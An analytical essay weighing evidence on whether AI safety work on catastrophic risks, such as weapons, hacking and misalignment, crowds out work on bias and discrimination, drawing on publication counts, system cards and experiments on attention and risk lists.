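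By this measure, safety as a whole made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and their attention to bias declined. Strauss and colleagues write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers".

That claim is stronger than their method supports, because they put each paper in only one category. A company paper that tested a model for racial bias might have gone under testing and evaluation. The researchers found the same problem with several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too much with its user, which they put under alignment.

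They also searched all the papers, whatever the category, for words connected with uses of AI in which discrimination does the most damage, such as hiring, recruiting and marketing. Only about five company papers (about 0.3% of the companies' output) and 16 university papers (about 0.4% of the universities') mentioned such terms in the title or abstract.

None of the eight categories covers weapons or catastrophic risk, so the study can't show that companies moved from bias to weapons. It found a relative shift from bias to alignment and testing, which can reduce catastrophic risk but also make a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk, but their counts can't separate the two effects.

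Companies may also have continued some work on bias without publishing it. The number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because it wanted to keep findings from competitors. The count also excludes system cards, where companies report many of their tests.

### Safety and ethics at ten conferences

A larger study from November 2026 covers the whole research field. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The first pass sorted papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. A second pass removed those that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing.

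| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2020 | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 318 (about 5%) |
| Number in 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Include studies of people | 1% | 11% |

The number of safety papers grew about 38-fold from a tiny base and overtook the number of ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers almost quadrupled in number, and their share of the total rose slightly. But their share at the machine learning and language processing conferences fell to 4.2%.

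The gap between 11% and 78% is partly due to how Silva defined harm. The model counted any mention of harm to people or social groups in a paper's abstract, even in a single sentence, but did not count catastrophic risk by itself. A paper about preventing AI-assisted pandemics could therefore be classified as not mentioning harm to people. The gap still shows that safety researchers seldom write about discrimination or other everyday harms. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none had it as a central topic.

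Catastrophic risks are almost as hard to find. Just 28 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about the subjects closest to them:

- 14 on scheming and deception by models;
- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities;
- two on controlling models that might be untrustworthy;
- one on biological risk.

By comparison, 1,778 ethics papers were mainly about fairness and discrimination. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (studying how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave well.

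These conferences included hardly any research on weapons, which counts against the view that such research has displaced work on bias. Still, the figure of 28 probably understates concern about catastrophe. A researcher may study interpretability to detect a deceptive model, and a red-teaming paper may include questions about pathogens. Silva also left out journals, workshops and companies' own reports, and work on weapons is more likely than most to appear there or to remain secret.

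The study is only indirect evidence about companies, because it doesn't separate their papers from everyone else's.

### How definitions change the result

Silva gave the models a definition of safety taken from companies' safety frameworks and researchers' agendas. It covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons and catastrophic risk. Silva calls such definitions "our main design decision".

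Under the study's rules for difficult cases, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Silva acknowledges that the finding that safety papers rarely discuss racial bias is partly a result of this rule. The study therefore also recorded the words each abstract used for racial harm, regardless of the paper's category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

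Some of the other papers were about harm caused by safety measures. For example, researchers had found that filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. A team that builds such filters would have good reason to read those papers, but might miss them if it followed only safety research.

The ethics category also covers more than bias. Privacy accounts for more than a fifth of it, and for almost half at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. So a rise in ethics papers doesn't necessarily mean more work on discrimination.

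These choices affect how papers are labeled. Silva compared labels with Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) for papers that appeared in both studies. *Mind the Gap!* used a wider definition of safety, which included making models robust to errors and explaining their decisions. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but for only 27% of those they had called safety. Silva's model had put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

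With the wider definition, safety would start higher in 2020, so its growth would probably look less dramatic, and it might have overtaken ethics earlier. Silva chose the narrow definition because it determines which risks oblige a company to act, which makes sense for studying company frameworks. But a reader who sees only "0.5% to 6.4%" could easily mistake it for the growth of all research on making AI safe.

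### Separation and overlap between the two fields

Roytburg and Miller, who studied which researchers write papers together, call the division between safety and ethics research "a structural reality with measurable consequences". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied whether papers in one field discuss the other. They used 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on safety, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers.

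They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined ideas from both. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

- 72 acknowledged the other field but kept the work separate;
- 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems;
- 32 mainly attacked the other side.

Open hostility is thus rare in the papers, though it may be loud elsewhere. The 95.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because a paper gets the lowest score simply for never mentioning the other field, and a researcher measuring bias in CV screening has no particular reason to discuss viruses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nevertheless describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields.

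The researchers also found that people in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility, and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller suggest sharing methods. For instance, someone auditing a hiring model could use interpretability tools from safety research to find out why it ranks one group lower. Both groups would benefit if companies had to explain how they test their models, so they have practical reasons to work together even if they never agree on which risk is worse.

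### Counting what a system card contains

System cards are closer to companies' actual work, because they report tests of a model that is about to go on sale. Their page counts are an unreliable way to compare effort across risks, because a card's length depends heavily on what the company published elsewhere.

Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google intended to release a fuller safety report only "once per model family". OpenAI had decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to November 5, 2026, includes 16 Gemini cards published or updated that year. One of them, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the previous model's card for its approach to evaluating ethics and content safety. Someone measuring effort by page count would find almost none on that subject, even if Google had repeated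 every test.

Firms often cover catastrophic risks in separate documents. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, hacking, automated AI research and manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives at least 67 pages to misalignment (pages 17–83), which a page count of Anthropic's system cards would miss. Page counts are also a poor guide to quality. METR, an AI evaluation group, reviewed that section in October 2026 and agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

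A smaller count can still indicate what a company chooses to emphasize. The table covers the executive summary that opens Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22. It counts sentences in the summary's passages on the Responsible Scaling Policy, hacking, and "safeguards and harmlessness". A sentence counts toward a risk only if that risk is its main subject.

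| Risk | Sentences | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 4 | Kept the expanded safeguards from earlier models |
| Hacking | 5 | Temporarily widened its safety margin |
| Misalignment | 1 | Kept its assessment that catastrophic risk was low |
| Bias | 0 | Reported no change |

Anthropic covers bias, its usage policy and users' wellbeing in one sentence, describing the model's performance as "broadly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 5. In a later sentence, it adds that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. Misalignment gets only one sentence even though the separate Risk Report is long, so sentence counts are a limited guide to the company's effort. They also can't show how many tests the company ran or what those tests cost.

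The order of topics is not a reliable guide either. Anthropic's November card covers biological threats and alignment risk in part 2, hacking in part 3, and harmlessness in part 4 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI does nearly the reverse. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI left its assessment of dangerous capabilities until section 10 but put its most serious finding, on hacking, in the opening overview.

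Some companies organize a model card entirely around severe risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) has sections on malicious use, loss of control, CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. These include all four risks specified in the EU code's safety chapter, which xAI signed. xAI already had its own framework for such risks, so the code may not be why the card covers them, but xAI's tests closely match the risks the company has promised to assess.

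### Which results affected a release

What a company did after a test reveals more about its effort than how many pages it wrote about the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing the model on September 3.

Anthropic offers a single model as two products because of the risk of misuse in hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has safeguards against such misuse, which is why the company can offer it to everyone. Organizations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research have to apply.

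No result on bias appears to have had a comparable effect on these releases, which could be because the results were good. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models performed much like earlier ones on bias, so it may have had nothing new to fix. But without a published limit, readers can't tell whether that performance was good enough or whether a worse result would have delayed a release.

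The same June card describes a present harm that did lead to action. The models had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the standing instructions the models receive in its chat application. A company can often fix a present harm this way without holding back the model.

Google goes beyond fixes for one present harm, child safety, by requiring a model to pass thresholds before release. It reports in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that the model met "required launch thresholds" for child safety, which specialist teams had developed. Thresholds are therefore not suited only to catastrophes, so that distinction alone can't explain why companies treat bias and weapons differently. Companies may find it easier to agree on what a model must never produce for or about a child than on how large a gap between groups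 is tolerable.

A review of system cards alone would miss some of firms' work on bias. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models for political bias and published the results in a separate report, "Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs", which concerns political slant rather than discrimination. Fox News described the report as finding a significant reduction compared with earlier models. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company used 500 prompts and acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias.

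### Outside ratings

Outside groups base their ratings mostly on the same published documents, so the ratings have many of the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' tests for dangerous abilities. For one developer, it lists at least six sets of biology tests, including questions about mistakes in real laboratory work and an evaluation by the outside group SecureBio. It also notes whether the developer compared the model with human experts, and cites pages 23 to 27 of a system card. This detail lets readers judge the tests as well as count them.

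The indicator covers only dangerous capabilities, so it can't show whether a company takes weapons more seriously than bias. SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have much the same limitation. A company could do better on either measure by publishing more about weapons, even if its work on bias stayed the same. Ratings may therefore both reflect and reinforce a difference in how much attention companies give the two risks.

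### What the evidence supports

The evidence is stronger on companies' decisions than on their spending. Anthropic and OpenAI choose safeguards or restrict access based on test results for hacking, and Anthropic also does so for biology. Both companies test for some kinds of bias, but they have not described a bias result that would change safeguards or access. Strauss and colleagues' figures support the narrower claim that, by early 2025, leading companies published less research on bias than universities did and had become less interested in it.

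Neither finding justifies an estimate such as "ten times as much on weapons as on bias". A company could provide much better evidence by publishing, for a single model, the staff time and money it spent testing each risk and how long it was willing to delay the release over each.

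## Whether one list dilutes attention or wins it for neglected risks

Surveys of the public give little support to the claim that hearing about AI catastrophes makes people care less about discrimination. But people's attention seems to be more limited than their concern. Clinicians, for example, act on a smaller share of reminders when they receive more of them. Nobody appears to have compared officials or companies that use a combined list of AI risks with those that use separate lists, so the evidence for both sides is indirect.

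### Four arguments about a shared list

The dilution argument assumes that attention is limited, so every risk added to a list takes attention from the others. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on assessing unlikely disasters, quotes a 2023 call by the editors of *Nature* to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee likewise warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's near-term concerns included cyberattacks and disinformation, so not everyone who makes this argument has discrimination in mind.

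Some people who worry about catastrophes make the same argument in reverse. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring AI developers to buy insurance only against catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, prefers a "narrow, deep" requirement to a "broad, shallow" one, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to prevent small accidents with their products. That reason applies less well to a biased hiring tool, because the rejected applicants are not the customers who bought it.

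Long lists may also turn into checklists that staff complete without examining anything, and drafters who need everyone's agreement may keep only what nobody opposes. *Expert Survey* (2025), which assesses 105 areas of technical research, argues that without explicit priorities, funders and policymakers may follow whatever is most visible and crowd out more useful work. The same objection can be made to NIST's list, which is ordered alphabetically rather than by priority.

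A company could also use a shared list as cover by pointing to its progress on the easy items. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one field may invoke the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. For example, a developer might publish a good fairness score under the heading of responsible AI without funding its weapons tests, or publicize its virus tests but never check its hiring tool for bias.

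One argument for a single list is that an unfamiliar risk gains credibility when it appears beside an accepted one. A May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Fairness advocates could likewise try to get discrimination into a document that security officials already take seriously.

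Each side may also gain allies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the two fields can form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators without settling their disagreements. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now could make later catastrophes worse, which gives the two fields another reason to cooperate. For instance, a pandemic might kill more people if AI-generated falsehoods had made them unwilling to trust health officials. The paper doesn't estimate how likely such connections are.

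The shared-methods argument doesn't require agreement on which risk is worse. Companies need testing, documentation and incident reporting for both kinds of risk, so they could build one system instead of two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields design evaluations together, and warn that separate fields tend to reinvent each other's tools. But a company that logs a biased rejection and a dangerous answer about viruses in the same database would still need different experts to judge them.

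All four arguments could turn out to be wrong:

| Argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Dilution | After a company's list grows, staff examine each of the original risks as thoroughly as before |
| Cover | Companies that publicize progress on easy risks do at least as much about hard ones as companies that don't |
| Legitimation | A risk that joins a respected list gets no more money, tests or rules than a similar risk left off it |
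| Shared methods | Companies with joint testing and reporting find no more faults, and save no money, compared with companies that keep them separate |

### Experiments with headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants, to test whether talk of existential risk distracts the public. The first two experiments had 3,000 people each and the third had 4,800. All were in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second.

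Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

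The headlines about existential risk had the expected effect on views of catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If concern about one danger crowds out concern about another, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
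|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and some would probably appear to come true by luck.

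Only one of the seven estimates is negative, a drop of 0.42 points. This fits the dilution argument, but it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not reappear in the larger third study. The only clear effect is an increase. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms as more likely.

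This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about combined lists, because no group read about both kinds of risk together. Participants could also rate every danger 9 out of 10 without choosing between them, whereas a company with three testers has to choose which risks they work on.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction only in individuals. It considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

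### Limited worry and limited attention

Environmental researchers have studied a similar question for decades. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people who become more worried about one threat become less worried about others. A rival hypothesis, affect generalization, predicts that they become more worried about other threats too. Researchers could test both during the COVID-19 pandemic.

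Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months.

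*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

The evidence is mixed. In *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that residents of Nanjing, China, considered air pollution less of a risk in 2022 than in 2018–2019. The air had become cleaner and trust in the government's ability to control pollution had risen, but neither change explained the result in the study's analysis. However, the researchers surveyed different people each time, and much else changed over those years.

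CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Both sides can use this finding, since a place on a list should make a risk seem more serious if it draws attention to that risk, but less serious if the other entries draw attention away.

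The findings on attention are more relevant to combined frameworks than those on worry, because a regulator can remain concerned about discrimination and still spend the whole month on a hacking incident.

### Longer lists of side effects

The closest experiments on the length of a risk list come from drug advertising. US advertisements have to mention common minor side effects as well as serious ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) found that adding the minor ones to the list makes a drug seem safer.

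In one of their experiments, 604 people read about an invented sleeping drug and rated the severity of its side effects on a seven-point scale. People who read about four serious effects, including memory loss and suicidal thoughts, gave an average rating of 5.85. Those who also read about headaches and dry mouth gave an average of 5.52. A third group read the full list with the serious effects in large, bold red type and gave an average of 5.84, so the highlighting removed the difference.

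Across six experiments, the longer lists lowered judged severity by about 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Sivanathan and Kakkar attribute this to people averaging the items instead of adding them up. If someone rates four serious effects at 6 each and two minor ones at 2 each, including the minor effects raises the total from 24 to 28 but lowers the average from 6 to about 4.7.

Forgetting the serious side effects doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, people who heard a full radio-style advertisement recalled more of the serious side effects than people who heard a version that omitted three minor ones, yet judged the side effects less severe.

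A US Food and Drug Administration study of about 1,500 patients found that they remembered serious risks better when an advertisement listed only serious risks they could act on, according to Fierce Pharma's *Surprise*. But viewers of the shorter list said they didn't have enough information, according to Pink Sheet's *TV Drug Ads* (2017).

Like the full advertisement, NIST's list doesn't mark some risks as worse than others. But participants in the drug experiments made one overall judgment, while a company is supposed to assess each AI risk separately. Discrimination is also a far more serious harm than a minor side effect such as dry mouth. The results probably apply best to someone who forms a general impression from a long list, such as a board member with ten minutes to read a summary. Whoever writes that summary could put the most serious risks first, in bold, without removing the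 others.

### AI researchers and two definitions of safety

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) tested whether including bias changes experts' support for AI safety research. In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted, and asked some of them whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now.

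Before answering, respondents read one of two definitions, chosen at random. Both described safety research as work aimed primarily at minimizing the potential risks of AI, and gave four examples:

- making algorithms easier for people to interpret;
- studying long-term existential risks;
- formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification;
- policy research on maximizing the public benefits of AI.

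The second version added a fifth example, developing methods to "identify, measure, and mitigate biases in AI models".

The addition made almost no difference. Among 1,329 respondents, average support under the two definitions differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.564). If about half the respondents saw each definition, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than 0.14 standard deviations. Across both definitions, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority.

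So, at least among researchers who answer surveys, mentioning bias neither drove away supporters of safety research nor attracted many new ones. This is weak evidence against both dilution and legitimation. But the first definition already covered work on bias, so some respondents may have had it in mind anyway, and adding one example is a small change. Respondents also didn't have to divide resources among risks, so a researcher who wanted all the new money to go to bias and another who wanted it all to go to loss of control could both have answered "much more".

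This comparison is still more informative than one between surveys from different years. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted more priority for AI safety, compared with 47% in a 2016 survey, but warned that the two surveys' different definitions might explain the increase. Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two definitions at the same time.

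### What gets officials' attention

Findings about the public may not apply to officials. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on US policy, found that experts mostly set the agenda, with little sign that the public steers policymakers toward AI's social and ethical effects. So even if a survey showed that voters care equally about bias and weapons, it might not predict which one a regulator will examine.

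The dissertation partly supports the legitimation argument. Social and ethical issues received more attention in US policy discussions, but some of that attention was superficial and secondary to economic growth and competition with other countries. *Looking through a policy window*, an article on the federal agenda, similarly credits advocates of AI ethics with "remarkable success" in gaining attention but finds that officials added the advocates' concerns to a traditional innovation strategy.

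Fairness thus appeared beside goals that officials already accepted, but it did not gain equal influence over policy. This also fits the cover argument, since a government can mention ethics in a strategy that is mostly about competitiveness. Neither work can show whether ethics advocates would have done better with a separate campaign.

The EU code makes addressing discrimination optional but keeps firm duties on four other risks, so it is a partial counterexample to the claim that drafters keep only what nobody opposes.

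A field experiment on state legislators suggests a way to test these arguments directly. For the dissertation *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails contained a story, expert information or background on the think tank. According to the dissertation, stories influenced legislators as effectively as technical information did.

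Researchers could repeat this with one email about discrimination, another about weapons and a third about both. If fewer offices followed up on discrimination after the combined email than after the one about discrimination alone, that would support dilution. If more did, that would support legitimation.

### Whether staff ignore longer lists

Medicine offers better evidence than consumer surveys on how professionals respond to many warnings at once. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City whose record system reminded them about vaccines, cancer screening and other recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for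 the same patient.

The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference, so the reminders seem to have been the problem, not a busy schedule. But Ancker and colleagues did not assign reminders at random, and they cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

*Public health communications and alert fatigue* found a similar effect on memory. For each additional message per week, the odds that a health care provider recalled the content of a particular message fell by 41%.

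A lone compliance officer working through NIST's 212 actions is in much the same position as these clinicians. Dilution is less likely among specialists at a large developer, because the people who test for bias may never open the weapons section. It could still affect the executives above them, who receive everyone's results. Ancker and colleagues' finding on repeats suggests that a company whose list is too long should remove duplicate questions before it removes any risks.

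It is harder to find evidence on whether talk of existential risk serves as cover for neglecting present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of one version of the argument, in which this talk generates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have increased concern about existential risk, and extra investment doesn't necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms.

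It also points out that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. This is weak evidence that they aren't using those harms as cover, because a company that was doing so would also talk about them a great deal. A proper test would compare what companies publicize with their actions, but their papers and system cards reveal too little about those actions.

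The main evidence from AI companies on shared methods is the G7 volunteers' report that one questionnaire improved communication between departments. Better communication is useful, but it doesn't show that the companies found more faults. A developer could check this by planting two faults in a test model, one that lowers the rankings of some job applicants and one that lets through questions about pathogens. It could give half its reviewers a combined form and the other half two separate forms, then count how many in each group found both faults.
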